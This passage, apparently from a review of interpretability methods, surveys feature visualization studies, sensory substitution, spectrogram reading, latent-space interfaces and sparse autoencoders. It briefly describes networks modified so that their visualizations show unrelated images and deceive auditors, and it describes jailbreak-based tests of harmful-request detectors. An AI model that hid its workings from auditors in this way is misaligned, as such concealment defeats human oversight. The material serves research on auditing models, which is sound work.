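Generated images might isolate what a unit responds to better than photographs, which contain coincidences. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most will also show dogs' faces, while a generated image might show only the eyes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this possible advantage. Participants saw versions of the same photograph with a square covering different parts, and judged which version would activate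 the unit more. They were right about 67% of the time with generated images, much the same as with photographs, and 60% of the time with no reference images. The generated images therefore helped a little, but there was no sign that they isolated the cause of a response better than photographs did.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about units in nine networks and found that none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Accuracy was around 80% with photographs and lower with generated images in every comparison. Accuracy fell sharply on harder versions of the task, so the 80% applies mainly to extreme cases.

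People can also score above chance on this kind of test without understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test for two networks but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about the unit. People should have had to guess, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other because the weakly activating images let them rule out the wrong answer.

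The same shortcut may explain some of the 82% and 92% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues reported, but their comparison still holds. In another condition, participants saw only one strongly activating image and had nothing to rule out, and they still did better with photographs, by 73% to 65%.

### Convincing images of the wrong thing

A generated image can also be entirely misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified networks so that their feature visualizations showed unrelated pictures, including the Mona Lisa, while the networks still classified ordinary photographs almost as well as before. In one case, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The supplier of a network could therefore deceive an auditor who relied on its visualizations.

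Few networks are built to deceive auditors, so their test of an unmodified InceptionV1 matters more in practice. They generated an image for each class and compared the activations it produced with those of real photographs. In the first two-thirds of the layers, photographs of cats produced activations about as similar to the generated cat's as to those of photographs of other things, such as flowers or pizza. The similarity to the generated cat rose only in the later layers. The generated image did activate the "cat" unit at the end, but the network had processed it differently from photographs of cats through most of its layers.

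Feature visualizations also call for caution because they show what a unit responds to most strongly, not how it responds to everything else. Two units could respond most strongly to the same image of a dog even though one responds to most dogs and the other to almost none. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs produce a unit's highest and lowest responses does not guarantee a correct prediction of whether its response to a new input will be closer to the highest or the lowest. People in the experiments above still predicted better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the method to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it.

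Newer methods produce images that people recognise more easily. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study with 174 participants in which the visualization method affected how well people predicted a network's response. MACO was one of the methods tested. The visualized units came from the output layer, where each stands for a named class, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar features deeper in a network.

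*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those from real reference photographs, instead of maximising a unit's activation. For images generated from a ResNet50 classifier, a separate network named the correct class 67% of the time with VITAL and 13% with MACO, compared with 69% for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the correct class.

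These are large improvements over other generated images. But VITAL starts from photographs that activate the unit, and the study did not show that people learn more from its images than from those photographs. A picture that resembles its reference photographs also picks up features that just happen to appear in them, such as the grass behind a bird. Görgün and colleagues try to reduce this by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response, so that the grass has less influence on a picture of a beak.

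In the most recent human tests, Colin and colleagues showed 377 participants a generated image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in each, all at once. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph or described it in words. They had no answer options to eliminate, so they had to rely on what they had understood. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median clicking score was 86 for an ordinary classifier and between 71 and 80 for four networks of similar size designed for more general use.

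Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the network with the lowest clicking score. They found features easier to interpret in networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas. A network's performance on other tasks made no difference. Because participants saw all three kinds of evidence together, the study cannot show how much the generated images contributed.

### A layered map of written descriptions

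Language models have no obvious equivalent of a generated photograph, so maps of their features usually rely on text. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, an interactive map of 36,864 features that a sparse autoencoder found in one layer of SmolLM2, a small language model. A single map of this many features would be too crowded to read, so the tool divides it into levels.

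For each feature, GPT-5 mini wrote a short description based on the 16 passages in which the feature was most active. Another model turned each description into a vector, and HUMAP, a layered version of UMAP, arranged these vectors. HUMAP takes random walks along the connections between neighbours and keeps the features visited most often as landmarks. A map of the landmarks gives an overview, and repeating the process gives a coarser one. When a user selects a landmark, the tool opens a map of the features that landmark represents on the level below.

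The top levels show broad groups, such as punctuation or programming. One landmark represented 20 features for symbols and markers, which split on the next level into programming symbols, placeholder text and list separators. Within the punctuation group, Marcílio-Jr and Eler found a rare feature for dashes and list markers. They support the tool with this worked example. They do not report testing whether it helps other users find features faster, or understand them better, than a search box does.

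Concept Explorer also places features by the similarity of their descriptions rather than their directions in the model or the passages that activate them. Two features that behave alike can end up far apart if GPT-5 mini described them differently. If a description is wrong, the map places the feature near others with similar descriptions, which makes the mistake look more plausible.

Feature 11714 shows how the map's labels could hide an unfamiliar concept. Its description mentions file extensions and the programming word "compile", but also "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". The map puts it under "Programming, glyphs, and emojis". The feature may be a meaningless mixture, or it may track something unnamed that these words share. A user browsing the programming group would have little reason to check which.

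## Codes and controls that people learn by practice

The pictures in the last section rely on skills people already have, such as noticing that two dots are close together or recognising a cat. People can also learn to read signs that mean nothing to them at first. Print is the most familiar example, but its readers already know the spoken language it stands for, whereas an activation may contain things nobody has put into words. The closest precedents for reading activations are devices that convert images or sound into touch, and experts who taught themselves to read pictures of speech.

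### Images on the skin

In the late 1960s, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues converted pictures from a television camera into touch, using a 20 by 20 grid of small vibrators in the back of a dental chair. Each vibrator buzzed when the matching part of the picture was bright, so a white square in front of the camera produced a square patch of buzzing on the sitter's back.

White, Saunders and colleagues (1970), in *Seeing with the skin*, tested 30 blind people, most of them blind from birth, and more than 50 sighted people in blindfolds. One task was to say whether a shape was a circle, a square or a triangle, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Progress depended heavily on the kind of practice:

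| Practice | Result |
|---|---|
| Camera fixed, no correction after mistakes | Near chance after 60 trials |
| Correction after mistakes | 60% correct after 54 trials, in about 6 seconds each |
| Correction, and control of the camera | 100% correct by the third set of 18 trials, in a second or less |

The more experienced users went on to learn to identify roughly 25 everyday objects, such as a telephone and a coffee cup. A new object could take 15 minutes to identify, but by its fifth appearance people often needed less than ten seconds. They also got faster at learning new objects. People described feelings on their backs when the camera stayed still, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. Some ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image.

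Some people who could recognise objects by their outlines needed many more hours to detect details inside the outline, such as the features of a face. *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired* also reports that learning took a long time and that outdoor scenes easily overloaded users.

A later device, the BrainPort, sends the picture to 400 electrodes on the tongue. Its standard training takes 15 hours over five sessions, according to *Successful tactile based visual sensory substitution use functions independently of visual pathway*. Vincent (2016) describes a study in which 15 hours of training improved people's ability to make out stripes and a white letter E on a black background, but not a black E on a white one. The letter has the same shape either way, so people learned something narrower than a general ability to perceive shapes.

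People can also learn to use such a code without experiencing it as sight. *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training* reports that 18 blind people and 10 blindfolded sighted people all improved at identifying shapes by touch over three months. Seven of the blind people also saw flashes of light that matched the touches, but none of the sighted people did.

With the vibrating chair, points next to each other in the scene stayed next to each other on the skin, and moving the camera shifted the pattern much as moving the eyes shifts the image on the retina. A display of activations would lack this advantage, because adjacent numbers in an activation, such as the 12th and 13th, usually have no special connection.

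### Vibrations, tones and pictures of speech

The psychologist Frank Geldard tried a code whose signals did not resemble what they stood for. Five vibrators on the chest could each buzz at three strengths and for three durations, which gives 45 signals, enough for the alphabet and the digits. White and colleagues report that after a few hours of training, people could receive messages about twice as fast as proficient Morse code operators.

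Codes made of sounds worked less well. After the Second World War, researchers at Haskins Laboratories tried to build a reading machine for blinded veterans that would turn printed letters into a code of sounds. Shankweiler and Fowler, in *Seeking a Reading Machine for the Blind and Discovering the Speech Code*, recount that the researchers overestimated how well people could learn such codes, partly because they thought of speech as an alphabet of sounds. In speech, neighbouring sounds overlap, because the mouth begins to shape a vowel while still producing the consonant before it. Listeners can therefore follow speech at speeds that would make a string of separate tones blur together.

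More recent devices convert sound into vibration. *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* (Eagleman and Perrotta, 2023) describes a wristband with four motors, each driven by the loudness of a different band of pitches. Deaf users felt the vibrations for one of 14 everyday sounds and had to pick the sound from three options. They improved with practice. After six months, one user said that he perceived the sound in his head, though Eagleman and Perrotta note that they cannot verify this. The paper lists the wristband's maker, Neosensory, among its affiliations.

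They estimate that conveying everything the inner ear detects would take several thousand motors. The wristband works with four because it discards most of the sound, so a wearer who can tell a doorbell from a barking dog might not be able to follow a conversation. Touch can convey speech, however. In the Tadoma method, people who are both deaf and blind rest a hand on a speaker's face and neck, and according to Eagleman and Perrotta, some have come close to understanding speech as well as hearing people do.

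Reading a spectrogram, a chart of sound, is the closest precedent for reading an activation. Time runs from left to right, pitch from bottom to top, and darker patches show more energy. A spectrogram contains most of the information in speech, but someone seeing one for the first time cannot pick out a single word. *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading* notes that early attempts to read spectrograms had limited success.

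Victor Zue, a speech scientist at MIT, practised reading spectrograms for an estimated 2,000 hours or more. In tests published in 1980, he labelled the speech sounds in spectrograms without being told any of the words. His labels agreed with those of phoneticians for 80 to 90% of the sounds, depending on the scoring method. *Performance of an expert spectrogram reader. II* analysed videos of an expert at work. The expert usually marked the boundaries between sounds in one pass from left to right, then labelled the easiest sounds first, mostly by recognising characteristic patterns.

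Other people have learned to read spectrograms to some degree. Five graduate students in a course that included some spectrogram reading identified about half of the sounds in unfamiliar sentences on their first guess, and another 30% on their second or third.

Reading spectrograms is slow even for an expert. With practice, the time needed to label each sound fell from about 12 seconds to about 3. Speech contains ten or more sounds a second, so reading it took at least 30 times as long as hearing it. If each label is a choice among 40 equally likely sounds, it carries 5.3 bits. At that rate the expert read about 1.8 bits a second, well below the ten or so bits a second that people manage in many practised tasks.

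Some of the practice may go into discovering where to look. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar (1987) asked novices to judge the sex of day-old chicks from photographs, a task that professionals spend years learning. The novices did little better than chance until they read brief instructions about which shape to look for. Then they did about as well as experts. Nobody can yet write such instructions for a machine-only concept. Zue also had a great advantage over anyone trying to read activations, because he already knew which speech sounds he might find.

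### A fourth dimension and a new colour

Four-dimensional geometry tests whether people can learn relations they have never experienced. *Higher Dimensional Graphics* (2021) points out that a four-dimensional object has to be shown in fewer dimensions before a person can see it. It cites an experiment by Michael Ambinder and colleagues (2009), who used virtual reality to show people line segments in four-dimensional space and asked them to judge lengths and angles. A line that extends one unit in each of the four directions has length 2, but its three-dimensional shadow has length 1.73, so a person who ignores the fourth direction will judge the line too short. People took account of the fourth dimension, even with little practice and no feedback, but the researchers described the mental images behind these judgements as primitive and short-lived.

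Tyson Aflalo and Michael Graziano (2008) had people practise navigating a four-dimensional maze on a computer. The participants learned to travel down a winding corridor and then point back towards its hidden start. These results suggest that practice can extend spatial reasoning by one dimension when that dimension obeys the same geometry as the other three. An activation of 4,096 numbers has 4,092 more dimensions than the maze, and there are no familiar rules for what moving along them means.

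Colour vision offers a clearer example of an entirely new percept. The human eye has three types of colour-sensitive cone cell, called L, M and S. Any natural light that activates M cones also activates some of the others. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (2025), Fong, Doyle and colleagues set out to activate M cones alone. They mapped the types of at least a thousand cones in each person's eye, tracked the eye's movements, and aimed tiny laser pulses at individual cells.

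People saw an unusually intense blue-green, which the researchers named olo. People had to add white light to olo before it matched the purest natural blue-green, which shows that it lies outside the normal range of human colour. Five people made 222 matches for olo and other colours. When the researchers deliberately aimed the pulses two cells away from their targets, the colour shifted back towards the laser's ordinary colour. People could also identify the orientation of a red line on an olo background when the aim was accurate, but had to guess when it was not.

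Olo required no training, so it shows that a new input can produce a new percept, but not that practice can. It's also a new mixture of the three existing cone signals rather than a fourth signal. The display was less than one degree wide, and the best-fitting model suggests that about two-thirds of the light absorbed by cones still reached the wrong ones. The practical gain for a display would be small, because adding a ninth hue to a set of eight raises the maximum information in a coloured square only from 3 bits to 3.17. People would still have to learn what the new colour meant.

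An additional type of cone could make more colours distinguishable. Eagleman and Perrotta describe gene therapy that gave colour-blind monkeys a missing light-sensitive pigment. After about 20 weeks, the monkeys could distinguish colours that had previously looked the same.

### Activations as coloured patterns

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong proposed applying the lessons of such devices to language models. A program would turn a model's activations for each text into a pattern of colours and shapes. A person would look at many texts, each beside its pattern, and later see the patterns alone. The patterns would look random at first, but the commenter expected people to develop a "text sense" that let them infer a text's meaning from its pattern.

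Another commenter doubted that this could work because each network starts training with random settings and so probably represents concepts in its own way. The original commenter replied that one AI system can take in another's activations directly, and that people have learned to sense their surroundings through a vest that converts a three-dimensional scene into vibrations.

The vest is weak support because its wearer can check what a vibration means by touching a wall, while the reader of an activation has no such check. The missing check matters less than it seems, since writing systems are largely arbitrary too, and people learn them because they stay the same. A program might be able to provide similar stability by translating each new network's activations into one fixed reference code. The translators that Jha and colleagues built between text networks suggest that this is possible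 in some cases, though not always for unfamiliar kinds of text.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the proposal with people, so there is no accuracy figure to set beside Zue's.

Such a test would need to pair the patterns with something other than the text, since people can already read the text faster than they could recover it from a pattern. In the couplet about the carrot, the interesting information was the plan to end the next line on "rabbit", which was not yet in the text. To learn to recognise plans, a person would need to see each pattern beside what the model wrote next, and then predict the model's behaviour from new patterns.

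A display can show far more information than people can hold in mind. In a grid of 12 by 12 squares, each in one of eight hues, every square carries 3 bits, so the grid displays 144 × 3 = 432 bits. People can reliably identify only about eight hues, since Miller's review put the limit at 3.1 bits. They can also hold only about four items in mind at once. If each item is a single square, they retain the colours of four squares, or 4 × 3 = 12 bits, which is less than 3% of what the grid displays.

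With practice, each item could stand for a larger pattern. Chess masters know perhaps 50,000 patterns, and a reader who knew as many could retain 15.6 bits per item, or 62 bits in four items. To retain the whole grid as four items, each item would have to carry 108 bits, and the reader would have to know about 3 × 10³² patterns.

A better design would put less information into the grid. The designer could divide it into four blocks of 6 by 6 squares, each showing one of 4,096 patterns that the reader has learned. That is about as many patterns as an educated reader of Chinese knows characters. The grid would then convey 4 × 12 = 48 bits, and the designer could use the spare capacity to make the patterns easy to tell apart. The full list of active features in the earlier example takes 1,436 bits, so it would fill 30 grids.

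Learning 4,096 unrelated patterns would be hard, so similar meanings should look similar. Someone who knew the pattern for "rabbit" could then guess at the one for "hare". The designer would have to find the features first and place related ones near each other. Colouring the squares with the raw numbers would not reliably make similar meanings look similar, because the numbers depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. But patterns that look alike are also easy to confuse, so a reader might mistake "lethal dose" for "safe dose" because the two are closely related in meaning.

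Readers would have even less to learn if the code were built from parts that combine. With 20 signs for a text's subject, 20 for its tone and 20 for what the model will do next, a reader could learn 60 signs instead of 8,000 separate patterns. This works best if each sign looks the same in every combination. Spectrograms are hard to read partly because the shape of a consonant changes with the sounds around it. Features in superposition can interfere with one another in a similar way.

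The code would also have to stay the same from one model to the next. Zue's 2,000 hours amount to about a year of full-time work. If a developer replaced the model every few months and the code changed with it, no reader would have time to become an expert.

Finally, learners would need feedback, as the dental chair experiments showed. They could correct themselves by checking their answers against the model's next words. They could also change a word in the text and watch how the pattern changed, which would give them something like control of the camera.

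### Learning by moving through a latent space

Some interfaces let people change a network's internal vector directly and see the result, without reading any of its numbers. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen described an early example in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), using a model that generates fonts from 40 numbers. To make a slider for boldness, they took the average vector for bold fonts and subtracted the average for non-bold fonts. Moving the slider adds more or less of this difference to the current font's vector.

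The model has learned to thicken each stroke and to make other changes that designers make in bold fonts, such as adjusting the spaces inside letters. Carter and Nielsen hoped that people would absorb such principles by using the tool and eventually think with them. They argued from examples and did not report a trial with users.

Hai Dang, Lukas Mecke and Daniel Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to recreate target images with GANSlider, a slider interface to the image generator StyleGAN2. Tasks with more sliders were harder and took more actions. A strip of preview images along each slider helped people move more purposefully, but the researchers found no evidence that it made them faster or more accurate.

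StyleGAN2 uses vectors of 512 numbers, far too many for a slider each. GANSlider therefore gives sliders only to the main directions found by PCA. But if the vectors lie on a curved surface, a single straight direction can lead off it, to places where the generator produces unreliable images. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGandr*, address this by using different directions in different regions. Their method has five steps:

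1. Sample many vectors from the latent space. Around each one, collect its neighbours within a distance *r* and measure how far they spread in each direction.
2. Repeat this for larger values of *r*. Spread along the surface grows in proportion to *r*, spread caused by curvature grows with *r*², and noise stays roughly constant. The number of directions with proportional growth estimates how many dimensions the surface has.
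3. Choose the largest *r* at which noise and curvature have little effect. Cover the sample with balls of that radius, centring each new ball on a random vector that no earlier ball contains.
4. Run PCA separately on the vectors inside each ball.
5. Show each ball as a small picture on a map. When a user selects one, display grids of generated images, with each grid varying two of that ball's directions.

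A small neighbourhood of a curved surface is nearly flat because the gap between a curve and a straight line touching it grows roughly with the square of the distance from the point where they touch. For example, on a circle of radius 100, a point 10 units along the circle from that point lies about 0.5 units from the line, and a point 20 units along lies about 2 units from it.

For pictures of wild animals, Li and colleagues estimated that the surface had five dimensions. Six local directions described the vectors more accurately than eight directions calculated for the whole space.

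Li and colleagues then asked 15 university students to recreate six target images with both LatentGandr and GANSlider. Although LatentGandr's method describes the latent space better, accuracy was about the same with both tools, and LatentGandr took more time and more interactions. Participants liked LatentGandr's map for finding a starting point and found GANSlider more intuitive for fine adjustments. With either tool, they often could not tell which visual features a control affected. Li and colleagues also show a case in which LatentGandr's image looked closer to the target even though its measured distance was greater, but one example they chose themselves is weak evidence.

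PolyGandr lets users define their own directions from examples. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PolyGandr*, use the formula

new vector = base + α × (positive example − negative example)

Here α sets the step size, and either example can be an average of several. In the invented network, the average animal is (1.5, −1.5, 2) and the average food is (−1.5, 1.5, 2), so the difference is (3, −3, 0). With α = 1, adding this difference to "carrot", (−1, 2, 1), gives (2, −1, 1), which is "rabbit".

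Users choose the base and the examples on a map made with UMAP, which places similar outputs close together. They can also pick a spot between existing outputs. The program then mixes the vectors of the nearby outputs, and can weight each one by the inverse of its output's distance from that spot. With one output 1 unit away and another 3 units away, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Users make their choices on the map, but the program mixes the vectors in the generator's latent space.

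In one demonstration, Li and colleagues made a direction for age from younger and older faces. Far along it, a woman's face also began to look male. They corrected this by adjusting which faces contributed to the "young" example. A user who moved the control far enough could see that the direction also affected gender, which the label "age" did not indicate.

There is less evidence from users. One engineer spent 40 minutes with a version that mapped 20,000 four-sided shapes for designing structures that unfold from flat sheets. The engineer found the map helpful for exploring very different shapes but preferred to refine a shape by moving its corners. Because this version defined each shape by its corner coordinates and used no neural network, the session is not evidence that people can learn a network's concepts this way.

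Maps can also help people who cannot describe what they want. *OnomaCompass* (Okamura, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) linked a map of 676 generated textures to a map of 235 invented words whose sounds suggest how a material looks or feels. Selecting a word highlights the textures generated from it, and selecting a texture highlights its word. Eleven people reported less mental effort and frustration with it than when they wrote prompts for an image generator, but rated the prompt-based tool easier to use.

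None of these three 2026 studies tested whether people came to understand the latent space. The students who used LatentGandr could see each image they produced, so they could approach the target by trial and error. In a stronger test, people would predict what a movement would do without seeing the result, then do the same again a week later.

This kind of learning would be slower with language models. A person can glance at a grid of 25 generated cat images and see which way the fur gets darker, but reading 25 passages of 100 words each would take ten minutes at 250 words a minute.

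## Splitting activations into labelled features

Reading passage after passage to learn what a control does is slow, so many language model researchers try to list the features in an activation instead. Such a list might include "animal, strength 2.1; cartoon character, strength 0.9". Because of superposition, a model can store more features than an activation has numbers, and researchers don't know in advance what those features are. They try to find them by training a small separate network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each activation as a sum of only a few of them.

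### Rebuilding an activation from a dictionary

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, a much longer list in which most numbers are zero. The decoder uses the code to rebuild the activation:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

rebuilt x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each d is a direction in the dictionary, usually of length 1, and the matching z is its strength. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions, while the language model itself stays the same. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, which training tries to make as small as possible on average:

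loss = (squared distance between x and rebuilt x) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second, the sparsity penalty, penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets how strongly.

In the invented network with three numbers per activation, an SAE could set c to the average activation, (0, 0, 2), and learn four directions:

| Entry | Direction | Active for |
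|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.71, −0.71, 0) | rabbit, mouse |
| 2 | (−0.71, 0.71, 0) | carrot, cheese |
| 3 | (0.41, 0.41, −0.82) | rabbit, carrot |
| 4 | (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82) | mouse, cheese |

"Rabbit" is then c plus 2.12 times entry 1 plus 1.22 times entry 3, which gives back (2, −1, 1). The sparsity penalty lowers every active strength by λ/2, so with λ = 0.5 the loss is lowest when the strengths are 1.87 and 0.97. A TopK SAE avoids this distortion by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest numbers in each code. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses a TopK SAE on a network trained on brain recordings.

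Real dictionaries are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. In one typical setting, about 160 entries were active at a time.

### One feature from start to finish

Training doesn't name the directions it produces, so for the map of SmolLM2 described earlier, Marcílio-Jr and Eler had GPT-5 mini name each feature from the 16 passages that activated it most strongly. They found these passages by running 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2. In each passage, they put double angle brackets around the token that activated the feature, and they asked for a description that was "concise but not too vague". GPT-5 mini described feature 18379 as capturing instructions to do something in a software interface, especially the verb "click".

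GPT-5 mini also wrote that these words are "often highlighted inside" double angle brackets. The researchers almost certainly added those brackets as markers that were not in SmolLM2's input. Labels for other features mention the brackets too, so part of what the map displays comes from the labelling procedure. A person checking the passages might notice the mistake, but checking all 36,864 features would take 614 hours at one minute each.

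The 16 passages that activate a feature most strongly may also be unrepresentative. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team noted that small activations often don't seem interpretable. A label based on the strongest activations may therefore be wrong about the weak ones.

### What a label's score measures

To check a label, researchers give it to a second model and ask that model to predict when the feature is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes three versions of the test:

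- **Simulation:** the second model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and researchers compare its predictions with the real strengths.
- **Detection:** it sorts whole passages into those that activate the feature and those that do not.
- **Fuzzing:** it judges whether particular tokens within a passage activate the feature.

The usual score for fuzzing and detection is the probability that the second model ranks a randomly chosen active example above an inactive one, so 0.5 is chance. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that both methods cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. Fuzzing scores also agreed best with people's ratings of labels (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). These correlations suggest that automatic scores are only a rough substitute for human judgement.

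Korznikov and colleagues used a form of detection to test labels for 200 features. GPT-4o mini wrote each label from up to 15 passages. A separate copy of the model then used the label to predict which of 100 new passages activated the feature; half of them did. For one standard design, its predictions were correct 90% of the time on average.

That figure is less impressive for rare features. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in a thousand, and its label is right for 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones. In a million passages, the label would fit 900 of the 1,000 active ones and 99,900 inactive ones. Fewer than 1% of the passages that fit the label would activate the feature.

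A plain average over features can also mislead because, as Smith and colleagues point out, a few unreadable features barely lower it even if they are active very often. Suppose 990 features score 0.9 and are each active on one token in a thousand, while ten score 0.5 and are each active on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.90, but it falls to 0.57 if each feature is weighted by how often it is active. The second number better describes what someone reading a real activation would see. Comparing scores across papers is also risky, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of their variance to choices in the labelling pipeline.

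### How the dictionary changes with its settings

The features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary, so they are not a fixed set of concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of different sizes on a one-layer language model and found that features split in the larger ones. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three. One responded mainly to letters in base64 and another to digits. After further investigation, the researchers concluded that the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

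Each dictionary gives a reasonable description at a different level of detail, much as an atlas can show a country or its provinces, so we can't infer how many concepts a model has from the number of features an SAE finds.

Feature absorption is more harmful because a feature that looks complete fails to activate in some of the cases it seems to cover. In *A is for Absorption* (2025), David Chanin and colleagues studied features that seemed to represent a word's first letter. One appeared to respond to words beginning with S but stayed inactive for "short", which activated a more specific feature instead.

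The sparsity penalty encourages a dictionary to merge a general feature into a more specific one. Suppose that a model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions, one for "begins with S" and one for "short", each with strength 1. A dictionary with both directions incurs a penalty of 2λ whenever the word appears. If it replaces the "short" direction with one halfway between the two, it can rebuild the same activation from that entry alone, with strength 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. The "begins with S" entry is then inactive for "short", although the model still represents the letter.

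A label for the general feature could still score well, since the exceptions may be too rare to appear in the test. But an auditor who used a feature labelled "poison" as an alarm could miss arsenic if an arsenic feature had absorbed the general concept.

Two SAEs can learn different features even when researchers train them in the same way on the same data. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. A feature found in one run but not another may still be real, because each run may find a different selection from a larger set. So failing to find a concept in one dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

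Every dictionary also leaves part of the activation unexplained. One of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had an FVE of 0.85, leaving out 15% of the variance. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) replaced some of GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in a dictionary of 34 million features, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name every borough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite such gaps as one reason for translating activations into sentences instead.

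### Tests with random numbers

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they chose. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together for each activation. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, using the correct number of entries and level of sparsity.

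When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. If real models behave similarly, SAEs are especially likely to miss machine-only concepts that a model rarely uses.

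In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with their parameters replaced by random numbers. The random networks had learned no concepts, yet in the larger models, labels for their features got fuzzing scores similar to those for the trained networks. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

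That last result helps explain the others. A random network scrambles the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still find a feature for "Tuesday" and a labeller can describe it correctly. Features of random networks tended to respond to just one or a few tokens in both early and late layers, while those of trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A high score therefore shows that a label matches a pattern in the text, but the network may have done nothing to create that pattern.

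Korznikov and colleagues put the random numbers in the SAE instead. In one version, they kept each dictionary direction close to its random starting point, at a cosine similarity of 0.8 or above. This SAE's labels scored 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. It was also about as good as the ordinary SAE for editing facts, such as changing the model's output to place Paris in Japan while keeping French as the language spoken there.

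However, "slightly" understates how far the directions could move. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost any useful direction is nearly perpendicular to a random one, and a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular target. These dictionaries could therefore learn quite a lot. Dictionaries with completely fixed directions did worse at some tasks, with an editing score of 0.57–0.62 instead of 0.72–0.74, though even the lower scores are high for random directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgement of SAEs.

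### The dispute over usefulness

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful if it helped people do something they otherwise couldn't. Smith and colleagues tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Their training examples included harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains. The final test used different jailbreaks and different types of harmless requests that looked harmful.

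The comparison was a linear probe, which learns a single direction from labelled examples. It was almost perfect, even on the new disguises. The best single SAE feature could not separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new disguises. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

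The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority, citing its own negative results and those of others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* had found that adding SAE features to ordinary probes did not consistently improve performance across many datasets.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the detection test does not measure what it seems to, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce a better detector. A rule based on a few readable concepts is not guaranteed to work better on new cases than one that uses the whole activation. He thinks a fairer test is predicting people's professions from short biographies, in data where gender and profession are correlated. Marks and his colleagues read the features' labels and switched off the gender-related features, without needing examples labelled by gender. Simply deleting gendered words was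 later found to work well too, which he accepts makes the result less impressive.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be worse than other methods at detecting or changing a known concept, but argues that they are powerful for finding concepts nobody had thought of, such as an unsuspected bias in a model. Smith and colleagues had one such success when they used an SAE to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They then corrected the data. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports finding similar flaws with simpler methods.

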